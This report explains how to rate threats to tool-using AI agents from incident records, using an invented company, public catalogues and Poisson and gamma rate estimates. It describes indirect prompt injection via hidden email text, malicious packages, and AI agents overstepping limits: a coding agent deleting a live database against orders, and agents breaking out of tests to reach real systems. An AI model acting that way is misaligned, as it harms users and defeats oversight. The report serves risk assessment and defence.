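# Rating the likelihood and severity of threats to tool-using AI systems from incident records

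## What a threat rating says and what it is for

A threat rating is an estimate of how often a particular kind of harm will occur in a given system over a given period, and of how bad that harm would be. Security teams have long rated threats to computer networks this way, and some now rate threats to AI agents, which are AI systems that run code, read mail, move files or spend money for their users. An organisation that deploys agents faces more threats than it has money and staff to guard against. Ratings help it decide which to deal with first and which it can tolerate for now.

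### From output to action

An agent acts through tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser, an email account or a payment service. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An agent typically plans the steps of a task, keeps a memory of earlier steps or runs, and uses tools, according to *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security advice.

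Tool use changes the risk. A language model alone produces text, and nothing happens until a person reads it and acts on it. In an agent, ordinary software acts on the model's output instead. The software sends the model the user's task along with any emails, files or web pages the task requires. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and the values to run it with. The software runs the call and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Unless someone has built in a pause for approval, nobody looks at a tool call before it takes effect.

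A mistake by the model can therefore do damage directly. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its risk assessment of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. A developer makes a routine request, and the model writes a database update but leaves out the condition that limits it to certain rows. The agent runs the update, which corrupts customers' booking records and triggers mistaken refunds. If the model had only shown the command in a chat window, the developer might have caught the error. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, records a real case of this type. In July 2025, a coding agent on the development platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing.

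An attacker can also cause the harmful tool call. The model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a sentence in an email can work like an instruction from the user. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in content the agent will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send data out of a company without the user clicking anything malicious. Kumar and colleagues class this case as a demonstrated capability, because nobody documented harm to a customer, and the Replit case as realised harm, because someone lost data.

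How much harm either kind of failure can do depends on the agent's permissions. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts gives the example of an imagined procurement agent. A company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access, including the power to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Two companies could run the same model with different permissions and face quite different risks, so a rating has to describe a particular deployment, not just the model.

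### The terms

The best-known method for assessing risks to information systems is the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide treats risk as a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it will happen. It counts human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as sources of threats, alongside hostile attack. This broad definition suits agents well, since an agent can destroy a database without an attacker being involved.

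The table sets out the terms needed to rate threats to agents. Its running example is an imagined agent that browses the web for a sales team and can read the customer list.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A described way in which harm could come about, with or without an attacker | A web page carries hidden text that instructs the agent to email the customer list to a stranger. |
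| Incident | An event in which a threat occurred | The agent reads such a page and emails the list. |
| Near miss | An event that would have caused harm had someone not stopped it or chance not intervened | The agent tries to email the list, but the file is too large to send. |
| Realised harm | A consequence that a real party suffered | Fraudsters use the list to cheat several customers. |
| Exposure | The amount of use during which incidents could have occurred | The agent carried out 50,000 browsing tasks last year. |
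| Likelihood | The expected number of incidents for a stated exposure or period, or the probability of at least one | The team expects one leak in every 100,000 browsing tasks. |
| Severity | The size of the harm if the incident occurs | A leak would cost the company its legal fees and some of its customers. |
| Control | A measure that makes an incident rarer or less harmful | The agent can send email only to addresses inside the company. |
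| Inherent risk | The risk without controls | The agent can email the list to anyone. |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains with the present controls in place | The agent can no longer email the list outside, but it could still paste the list into a web form. |

Record-keepers differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. A team that logs every blocked attempt will report many more incidents than a team that logs only losses, even if their agents behave identically. Each record must therefore state whether it includes events that caused no harm.

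A likelihood estimate means little unless it specifies a period or an amount of use. NIST asks assessors to fix a time frame, such as the next six months or the next year, and then to estimate separately how likely the event is to begin and how likely it is to do harm once it has begun. For the browsing agent, the first is the chance that it meets a page with hidden instructions, and the second is the chance that it follows them and the list gets out. Limiting outgoing email considerably reduces the second chance but not the first. The amount of use matters because the company's total risk can rise without the agent becoming more dangerous per task, as when the sales team doubles its use of the agent and leaks double too.

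The difference between inherent and residual risk shows how much a control reduces the risk. In the booking-system example, Van hamme and colleagues rated the risk of corrupted records as high when the agent could write to the database and moderate when it could only read. Both ratings rest on the researchers' judgement. Incident records come from systems whose owners had already put some controls in place, so a count of incidents reflects the residual risk in those systems. A company with weaker controls should expect a higher risk.

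### The risk matrix

Once a team has judged likelihood and severity, it usually combines them in a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a priority to each pair of likelihood band and severity band. *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (Stoneburner, Goguen and Feringa, 2002), the NIST guide that the 2012 edition replaced, gives a simple version. It assigns each band a number and multiplies the two numbers for each pair. A score from 1 to 10 is low risk, above 10 and up to 50 is medium, and above 50 is high.

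| Likelihood | Low severity (10) | Medium severity (50) | High severity (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High (1.0)** | Low (10) | Medium (50) | High (100) |
| **Medium (0.5)** | Low (5) | Medium (25) | Medium (50) |
| **Low (0.1)** | Low (1) | Low (5) | Low (10) |

Suppose a team rates a threat as medium for likelihood and high for severity. The score is 0.5 × 100 = 50, which makes it a medium risk. The numbers are conventions used in the guide for illustration, so the score has no unit.

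The matrix is used to decide how urgently to act on a threat. Stoneburner and colleagues attach an action to each risk level. For a high risk, the organisation may keep the system running but must put a corrective plan in place as soon as possible. A medium risk also requires a plan, within a reasonable time. For a low risk, the official who authorises the system decides whether to act or accept the risk. However, the matrix can misorder threats in ways that matter when a company ranks its own.

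Choosing a control is a separate decision, and the matrix is a poor guide to it. A manager deciding whether an approval step is worth the hours it takes needs an estimate of the losses it would prevent, which a rating of "medium" doesn't provide. Stoneburner and colleagues note that ratings in words make it hard to compare a control's costs and benefits, but also that readers may not know what a figure means without an explanation in words. NIST cautions in the later guide that risk assessments are often imprecise and depend on the quality of the data and the skill of the assessors. Assessments also go out of date as systems and threats change, a particular worry with agents because their owners can give them a new tool in an afternoon.

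### From judgement to incident records

The practice came to computing from safety engineering, where engineers rate a possible failure by its probability and consequences before deciding whether to redesign. People in aviation have also long collected incident reports so that others can learn from them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System gathers voluntary reports and merges those that describe the same event. Kumar and colleagues take it as a precedent for their own catalogue. NASA warns users that the reports cannot show how often such events happen overall.

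When NIST adapted the approach to information systems, it relied little on counting past incidents. In the 2002 guide, the likelihood of an attack is high if the attacker is motivated and capable and the controls are ineffective, so an assessor can rate it without any past cases. Under the 2012 guide, assessors typically rate the likelihood of attacks from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets, while for accidents NIST points them to historical evidence and other data. Using incident records to rate an agent's own mistakes is therefore well within the established method. Using them to rate attacks goes beyond it, and past counts can mislead because attackers change tactics when defences improve.

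In the first years of language-model applications, there were few incidents on which to base threat ratings. To list the ten most critical vulnerabilities in these applications, OWASP (2023) collected proposals from a team of nearly 500 experts, who described 43 distinct threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. According to the security company ReversingLabs, Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project behind the list, says the risks were purely theoretical at the time. By 2026, enough incidents had become public that OWASP could test its experts' opinions against thousands of them.

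Assessments of single systems still rely mostly on judgement. Van hamme and colleagues adapted the NIST method to agents and assigned every likelihood by expert judgement. They suggest that results from security tests or logs from daily operation could improve the estimates. A company's own logs are particularly attractive because they can record how many tasks the agents ran as well as how many went wrong. Public catalogues seldom include the number of tasks run.

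### An invented company

From here on, this report illustrates the method with one invented company and invented figures. The company's agents carry out 400,000 tasks a year. Some are coding agents, which write and run software, and the company also uses an email assistant. Its security team has picked out four threats.

**Threat A is indirect prompt injection that leaks data.** An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and passes confidential records to the sender. The attack takes little skill. In the version Van hamme and colleagues analyse, a malicious customer writes to a support address and hides the instructions in an attachment, for example as invisible characters. The assistant has to read customers' emails to do its job, so the company cannot simply block the attacker.

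**Threat B is destructive action with no attacker.** A coding agent deletes or overwrites something of value during ordinary work, as in the Replit case. OWASP places such failures under "excessive agency". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that this category covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs. Threat B is narrower because it excludes manipulation.

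**Threat C is a malicious tool or package.** A package is ready-made code that a developer or coding agent downloads and runs. Attackers publish harmful packages under names that match or resemble those of legitimate products. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that a tool can send instructions back to the model that called it, and that agents tend to pick tools with persuasive descriptions, which an attacker can write.

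**Threat D is runaway spending on paid services.** An agent repeats a step that costs money each time, such as calling another company's model or renting a server. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, says that one request can turn into dozens or hundreds of unseen operations. An attacker may set off the loop, or the agent may keep retrying a failed step. Threat D covers both causes because the company pays either way.

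The wording of each threat determines which incidents count towards it. If a malicious email led a coding agent to delete a database, the incident would not count towards threat A, because no data leaked, or towards threat B, because there was an attacker. The team could widen one of its descriptions or add a fifth threat, but it should decide before it starts counting, or two people reading the same log will get different totals.

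The team has not yet rated any of the four threats, because it must first assemble a record of incidents whose contents it understands. It then estimates likelihood by comparing the number of incidents with the number of tasks and adjusting for incidents that nobody reported. It rates severity separately, since a rare incident may do far more harm than a frequent one. With both estimates, it can rank the four threats and compare the ranking with what experienced people would have expected. Finally, it chooses controls by weighing the losses each would prevent against its price and the work it would delay.

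## Assembling the incident record

An incident record is a list of events described in the same fields, so that a team can count and compare them. The invented company needs one list of its own incidents and another of incidents elsewhere, because its own agents may not yet have met the rarer threats. It can build both lists in the same way:

1. Choose the sources, and note what each one collects and leaves out.
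2. Fix the counting unit, which is whatever counts as one incident.
3. Merge reports that describe the same event.
4. Code each record, which means labelling it from a fixed set of options, such as "attacker" or "no attacker".
5. Mark as unknown anything the source does not establish.

Teams easily forget to record missing details as unknown. For example, a news story about a deleted database might not mention an approval step, so someone enters "no approval step". After fifty such entries, agents without approval steps will appear to cause most of the damage, although nobody checked which agents had one.

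### What the sources collect

Several organisations already keep public catalogues of AI incidents, each with its own rule for what to include. Human editors compile the AI Incident Database from press articles and other public reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the editors admit near harms as well as harms, so the database includes an entry on self-driving cars that ran red lights. If harm has yet to occur or come to light, the editors file the case separately as an "issue". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls such a case a hazard, and its monitor lists hazards alongside incidents. The two totals therefore cover different things, and adding them together would probably count many events twice, since both projects draw on similar public reports.

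The table compares the main sources. Its entries on the four public catalogues draw on Paeth and colleagues and on Kumar and colleagues, who surveyed the catalogues before building their own.

| Source | What it collects | Limits for rating threats to agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms involving any kind of AI | Labels for autonomy and cause are optional |
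| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards, found by grouping news articles | Labels cover harm, severity, place and the people affected, but not how an agent failed |
| AIAAIC repository | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | Labels cover risk, harm, sector and governance, but not how an agent failed |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database, with new labels for cause and severity | It adds no events of its own |
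| Vulnerability databases | Weaknesses in software, each with a standard number | A weakness may never have led to an incident |
| Developers' disclosures | Incidents that AI companies publish about their own models | Many come from training and testing |
| The company's own logs | Whatever the company records about its agents | They cover only the threats the company has met, and most alerts may be false |

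Incident records often lack optional labels. Paeth and colleagues report that in 2024 the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, 188 of which were labeled under its scheme for technical causes. A team that wants to know how agents fail would have to read most of the underlying reports itself.

Developers' disclosures became a larger source in 2026. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between July and October, of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing. The executive's own tally, which includes other documented cases, is over 80, but the article gives no counting rule, so readers can't check it. Unusually, one of the disclosures includes the amount of use. SC Media's *AI testing contracts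 need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Because the models had been set hacking exercises, these results are a poor guide to how often an office assistant will go wrong.

A company's own logs cover the agents and tasks it needs to assess, but someone has to separate the incidents from legitimate work. Snowflake, a data company, tested a detector of dangerous agent activity on its internal logs and published the results in *Beyond the Prompt*. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector had flagged. They confirmed 21, classed 561 as authorised engineering or security work, and left 28 unresolved. Much legitimate work, such as checking permissions or fixing a broken system, looks like an attack when seen one command at a time. Counting these alerts as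 incidents would have given a total about 29 times the confirmed number.

The best source for the invented company depends on the threat. Researchers and vendors publish many attacks like those in threats A (leaks through prompt injection) and C (malicious tools and packages), so public sources will show how they work. For threat D, runaway spending, the company should start with its own invoices, because Kumar and colleagues found too few sources that reported financial losses to analyse them.

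### One event or many

Two people can read the same reports and reach very different totals because they count different things. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record this as one incident or as one for every family. Chatbots raise the same difficulty, since one fault can produce the same wrong answer for thousands of users. The database's editors have proposed classing a case as a "variant" if it shares its causes, type of harm and AI system with a known incident.

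Whether to merge related incidents into one record depends on what the record is for. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had reached real systems during tests run with Irregular, an outside testing firm. SC Media reports that Irregular later traced its customers' incidents to a single fault in one test scenario. Someone looking for faults to fix would count one incident, while someone measuring harm would count every organisation that a model broke into. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test through a previously unknown software vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That intrusion appeared in the news alongside the others, but it needs its own record because it had a different cause.

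The invented company can count both affected tasks and causes if it opens one record for each affected task and gives records with a common cause the same cause number. If an attacker sends one malicious email to ten of the company's addresses and the assistant obeys it each time, the team records ten affected tasks and one cause. It can report either number, provided it states which.

### The Agent Incident Registry

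The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues closed to new entries in September 2026, is a worked example of the whole procedure. They searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. They then looked for pairs of candidates with the same identifier, the same source or quotation, the same vendor and date, or similar titles. One of the researchers, the curator, reviewed every proposed match and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Without this step, the total would have been 24% too high.

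Kumar and colleagues added a candidate incident to the registry only if they could retrieve a source and quote a passage from it that supported the event. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked such support. A quotation proves only that someone made the claim, and 30 of the records rely on second-hand reports.

A record in the registry can describe a single event, a whole campaign, a coordinated security warning or a distinct vulnerability, so a malware campaign with thousands of downloads counts the same as one deleted database. A company can use the registry to learn what kinds of failure have occurred, but it cannot add up the records to find how many people those failures affected.

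Each record also has a label for the AI's causal role. The agent itself acted in 380 records. The AI system was the target in 69, and a person acted on its output in 36. In the other two, a tester only got a response from the system. Kumar and colleagues used the 336 records in which a generative system, such as a language model, took the action for most of their analysis. This excludes physical machines that run on other kinds of AI.

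Deciding who acted takes judgement, and Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records as debatable. Among the 380 records in which they decided the agent had acted, 33% involved realised harm. That share could be from 27% to 42%, depending on how one settles the debatable cases. A second person checked every label but could see the curator's choices, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would have agreed. A company could measure this for its own record by having two employees label the same sample without conferring.

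Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest. Their employer sells security products for agents, so it gains when agents look dangerous. They acknowledge that this conflict bears on what they collected and how they labelled it. They plan a correction process independent of the employer but had not started it when they closed the catalogue. However, each record links to its source, so a sceptical reader can check the cases that matter most.

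### Realised and demonstrated harm

The registry's most useful label separates actual harm from harm that someone only demonstrated. A researcher's attack on a live product counts as a demonstration unless it affects somebody outside the test.

The email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, is therefore a demonstration, even though the paper describing it has "real-world" in its title. For the invented company, it is good evidence that an outsider could make an email assistant leak data, so threat A belongs on the list. But it does not count as an actual leak, whereas the Replit deletion counts as one destructive action under threat B.

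A separate label records how each event became public. The two labels turn out to be closely linked.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: someone observed an attack or an attempt | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure: the system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a weakness in a product | 199 | 2 (1%) |
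| Research demonstration: researchers showed that an attack works | 86 | 3 (3%) |

The exceptions show why the registry needs both labels. In one research demonstration, the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented, so the harm was real. By contrast, 18 of the records from the wild involved no realised harm. The registry therefore includes near misses, which a team that wants only losses has to filter out.

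Across the whole catalogue, 184 of 487 records (38%) involved realised harm. This share depends mostly on who publishes, so it should not be read as the chance that an agent failure hurts someone. If researchers had published another 200 harmless demonstrations, it would have dropped to 27% without any change in the agents. Among the 336 records of generative systems that acted, 75 come from one independent research site, and none of those involved realised harm. Leaving that site out raises the share of realised harm in this group from 24% to 31%.

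Kumar and colleagues state that their counts do not estimate how often agents fail, how risky a vendor is or how well a control works. They do not know how many tasks the agents carried out, and companies seldom report an attack that a control stopped. For 390 of the 487 records, their sources contain no information about how controls performed.

A team can still use the registry to check its list of threats for gaps. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every test involves an attacker's instruction hidden in the data that a tool returns, so none covers the 92 failures that happened without an attacker. A company that based its list on these tests would include threat A but miss threat B.

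### Why autonomous agents look more harmful

Kumar and colleagues also labelled each event by how independently the system acted, regardless of what its maker advertised. They classed EchoLeak as an "assistant" case because Copilot retrieved the email while responding to a user. They classed Replit's agent as "semi-autonomous" because it ran several damaging commands without asking, but within a task a user had given it. A bot that chose and published posts without human approval was "fully autonomous". A fourth label, "approval-gated", applies when an important action needed a person's confirmation.

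Among the 336 records, 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems had realised harm, compared with 8% of those involving assistants. Most of this difference disappears in the table, which groups the same records by how they became public, so the overall percentages don't show that autonomy makes an agent nearly seven times as harmful.

| Autonomy during the event | Realised harm in attacks in the wild and safety failures | Realised harm in disclosures and demonstrations | Realised harm overall |
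|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 7 of 83 (8%) |
| Approval-gated | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 40 of 169 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Attacks in the wild and safety failures nearly always involved harm, while disclosures and demonstrations almost never did, whether the system was an assistant or fully autonomous. The overall share of records involving harm differs between the two types of system because 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems.

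In a separate check on all 487 records, Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares as if every autonomy group had the same mix of disclosure routes. The results were 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems, 34% for semi-autonomous ones and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Some of these figures depend on only one or two records in a category, so the remaining differences mean little.

This does not prove that autonomy is harmless. Measuring its effect would require knowing how many tasks each type of system performed, or comparing systems that differ only in their autonomy, and the registry lacks the data for either. The invented company therefore should not use the 54% and 8% figures to justify an approval step, or the recalculated figures to reject one.

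### What the company should log itself

As an incident happens, a company can write down much of what the public record lacks. The closest thing to official advice on this is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. Its full title refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but they note that the practices may also apply to companies that use such agents.

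NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the definition excludes prompt injection, in which the agent follows an attacker's instructions. If the invented company logged only control incidents, it would record a coding agent that deleted a database against orders (threat B) but omit every leak under threat A. It should treat "control incident" as one label among several.

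The agencies' definition of a near miss also differs from the one used for the company. For the agencies, it is an event that almost became a control incident, and a control incident need not harm anyone. Suppose a coding agent ignores a ban on changes and tries to delete a database, but happens to pick an empty copy. The agencies would call this an incident because the agent broke a rule. For the company, it is a near miss because only chance prevented a loss. A record with separate fields for the breach and the harm works under both definitions.

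National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary of the practices, says organisations should also preserve rejected actions and tool calls as far as an investigation needs them. They should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that let an investigator reconstruct what the agent did, and the agents should have no access to those logs.

Records of blocked actions are useful for rating threats as well as for investigating incidents. If a company logs only successful leaks and sees none all year, it cannot tell whether nobody attacked or its email filter stopped every attempt. The two cases call for different decisions about the filter. Blocked attempts need their own label, however, because otherwise a company that improves its detection will appear to have become less safe.

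The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that the agencies' list of things to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The criticism is fair for a company like the invented one. If a supplier hosts the agent, the supplier may hold the log of its steps, while the company's own email server and database record what the agent did there. The company can also use those records to check the agent's own description of its actions. The executive adds that companies often delete logs after 90 days, which may be too soon, since OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach and Google took about four months to confirm another.

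Outside parties will report some incidents. Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted about its test runs had not noticed the intrusion, according to SC Media. NIST, NSA and CISA advise setting up a channel for affected third parties to report incidents, and the record should show which incidents were discovered that way.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop asked for a common format. NIST also plans to examine how logging should change for AI. Until a common format is ready, the company can use the fields below. Several follow Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, which recommends keeping evidence of who owned an agent, what permissions it had at the time, why the system allowed an action and what the agent had read. The example is an invented near miss under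 threat A.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Record number and cause number | Record 31, cause 12 |
| Time of the event and time of discovery | 3 March, 10:14; discovered 3 March, 15:30 |
| Agent, model version, owner and account used | Email assistant, current version, customer support team, its own mail account |
| Task and permissions in force | Answer a complaint; may read customer records and send email |
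| Material read beforehand, with its source | An attachment from an unknown sender, containing invisible text |
| Action attempted | Email 200 customer records to the sender |
| Decision on the action, and what made it | Refused by the outgoing mail filter |
| Trigger: attacker, no attacker or unknown | Attacker |
| Control incident: yes, no or unknown | No, because an attacker gave the instruction |
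| Outcome: blocked, completed without harm, realised harm or unknown | Blocked |
| Loss in money, data and working hours | No data lost; two hours of staff time |
| How the company found out | Alert from the mail filter |
| Evidence and its location | Mail server log and a copy of the attachment |

The company should also log how many tasks each type of agent completes, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong, so it can turn its incident counts into likelihoods.

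## Turning incident counts into likelihood

To turn a count of incidents into a likelihood, a team divides it by the exposure, such as the number of tasks its agents ran. Suppose agents deleted important files six times last year at a bank and twice at a law firm. The bank's agents ran 3 million tasks and the law firm's ran 200,000. The law firm therefore had the higher rate, with ten deletions per million tasks compared with the bank's two.

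A rising count is just as ambiguous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count can rise because people report more incidents, because they use AI more, or because each use is more likely to cause harm. They add that for most kinds of AI harm, figures on use either do not exist or are not public.

*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) argues that incident reports provide neither rates nor valid comparisons without a defined population at risk. Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem in studying disease, and the paper applies their methods to agents. Its model is the Nurses' Health Study, which compared strokes among smokers and non-smokers over 908,447 person-years (one person-year is one woman followed for one year). For agents, the paper replaces years with completed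 tasks, because a fast model does more work in an hour than a slow one.

### Choosing a unit

Tasks are not the only possible unit of exposure, and each unit can mislead in its own way.

| Unit | Useful for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Comparing agents that do similar jobs | One task may be a short reply and another a day of coding |
| Tool call | Harm tied to one type of action, such as deletions per database command | An agent that splits the same job into more calls looks safer |
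| Deployment, meaning one agent in use for a year | Faults present from the start, such as excessive permissions | A busy agent counts the same as an idle one |

The best unit is usually the one closest to the opportunity for harm. That would be emails from outsiders that the assistant reads for threat A (leaks through prompt injection), and packages installed for threat C (malicious tools and packages). The invented company uses tasks for all four threats, because other firms report that figure and it allows the threats to be compared. It should check now and then whether its tasks have changed, because a longer task contains more chances to go wrong. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months.

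The count and the exposure must also refer to the same thing. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries for 2025, but estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Dividing 12 by the total number of conversations would give a rate at least 800 times too low. To prevent such errors, they recommend writing the question out in full: among which subjects, with what opportunity for harm, how many events occur in what period? For threat A, the company might ask how many of the tasks its agents run in a year end in a leak caused by hidden instructions.

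Some companies would struggle to count the tasks their agents perform because they do not know which agents they have. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* reports that only 53% of security teams had a full and accurate record of every agent in production, according to a poll of security leaders by the software company ServiceNow. If an unregistered agent deletes a database, the company counts the incident but leaves the agent's other tasks out of the exposure, so the estimated rate is too high.

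### From a count to a range of rates

The invented company belongs to a pool of firms, also invented, that share their records. Last year the firms' agents ran 20 million tasks in total. The firms reported 2 incidents of threat A, 24 of threat B (destructive action with no attacker), 6 of threat C and 40 of threat D (runaway spending). These counts exclude blocked attempts.

Dividing 2 by 20 gives threat A a raw rate of 0.1 incidents per million tasks. With so few incidents, however, luck has a large effect on the count. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson model, which assumes that incidents occur independently and at a constant rate. If the rate is λ per million tasks and the exposure is t million tasks, the probability of exactly n incidents is

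P(n) = (λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n!

If the true rate for threat A were 0.1, the pool would report an average of two incidents a year, but exactly two in only 27% of years, none in 14%, and five or more in 5%. A count of two is therefore compatible with a wide range of true rates.

A team can describe that range with a gamma distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible rate. The team can read its two parameters, a and b, as a record of a incidents in b million tasks. The team chooses a starting distribution, known as the prior, and then adds the data. After n incidents in t million tasks, Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + n, b + t), and its mean is (a + n) / (b + t).

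The prior Gamma(0.5, 0) is a common choice for a team that wants its estimate to depend almost entirely on the data. It is equivalent to half an incident in zero tasks, and it becomes a proper distribution once the team adds some exposure. For threat A, the result is Gamma(2.5, 20). The mean is 2.5 / 20 = 0.125 per million tasks, and the rate has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.02 and 0.32. The table gives the results for all four invented threats.

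| Threat | Incidents in 20 million tasks | Raw rate per million | Mean with the prior | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaks through prompt injection | 2 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.02 to 0.32 |
| B: destructive action | 24 | 1.2 | 1.225 | 0.79 to 1.76 |
| C: malicious tool or package | 6 | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.13 to 0.62 |
| D: runaway spending | 40 | 2.0 | 2.025 | 1.45 to 2.69 |

The upper end of the interval for threat A is about 15 times the lower end, while for threat D it is less than twice the lower end. The intervals for A and C overlap. Although the pool had three times as many reported incidents of C as of A, there is about an 8% chance that A is more frequent.

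If the team has an earlier estimate, it can keep a at 0.5 and choose b so that the prior's mean matches that estimate. An earlier estimate of 0.5 per million would give Gamma(0.5, 1), and the updated mean for threat A would be 2.5 / 21, or 0.119 per million. The prior has little effect here because it is equivalent to one million tasks, while the pool contains 20 million.

### When nothing has happened

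Medical researchers often have to interpret a count of zero, as when a drug trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. If each of n patients has the same probability p of the side effect, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, which gives the "rule of three": if an event never occurs in n observations, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n.

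If the pool had reported no leaks in its 20 million tasks, the rule would put the rate below 0.15 per million. If the company had no leaks in its own 400,000 tasks, the rule would only put the rate below 7.5 per million, or three leaks a year. The company can therefore learn very little about threat A from a clean year, since it would have one 96% of the time at the pool's raw rate. To lower its own limit to 0.1 per million, it would need 30 million tasks without a leak, which would take 75 years at its present volume.

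The company should not treat this upper limit as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of side effects not observed in trials. If the team entered 7.5 for threat A beside the pool's 2.0 for threat D, a leak it had never seen would outrank the most frequent threat in the pool. The gamma method avoids this. With no leaks in 20 million tasks, it gives a mean of 0.025 per million, although this figure depends heavily on the prior.

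A count of zero also means little if nobody was looking for incidents. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A company that keeps no log of outgoing email might report no leaks however many it had. Unreported incidents also lower counts above zero and need a separate correction.

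### The company's year

The company runs 0.4 million tasks a year, so it multiplies each of the pool's raw rates by 0.4. The result, m, is the expected number of incidents in a year. Under the Poisson model, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m).

| Threat | Expected incidents a year | Equivalent to one every | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaks through prompt injection | 0.04 | 25 years | 4% |
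| B: destructive action | 0.48 | 2 years | 38% |
| C: malicious tool or package | 0.12 | 8 years | 11% |
| D: runaway spending | 0.8 | 15 months | 55% |

An expected 0.8 incidents in a year means less than an 80% chance of an incident, because some years will have two or more. "One every 25 years" is best read as 25 companies of the same size, one of which has a leak this year. It doesn't mean that one company can expect 24 quiet years, since its agents will have changed too much by then for the rate to apply. The figure is also rough, as the interval for threat A runs from one leak in about 120 years to one in about 8.

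These intervals account only for random variation in the number of incidents. They apply only if the company's agents are similar to those in the pool and next year is similar to last year.

### Different tools and permissions

The pool's rate is an average over agents that do different work. Suppose that half of its 20 million tasks went to agents that never read outside email. Those tasks could not have led to a leak under threat A, so both leaks occurred in the other 10 million. For a company whose agents all read outside email, the expected number of leaks would double to 0.08 a year.

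Agents that run the same model can perform differently on identical tasks, so a shared model does not make the company's agents comparable to the other firms' agents. Jiang and Colditz gave 106 agents, built on nine models, the same 20 data-analysis tasks. When two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs.

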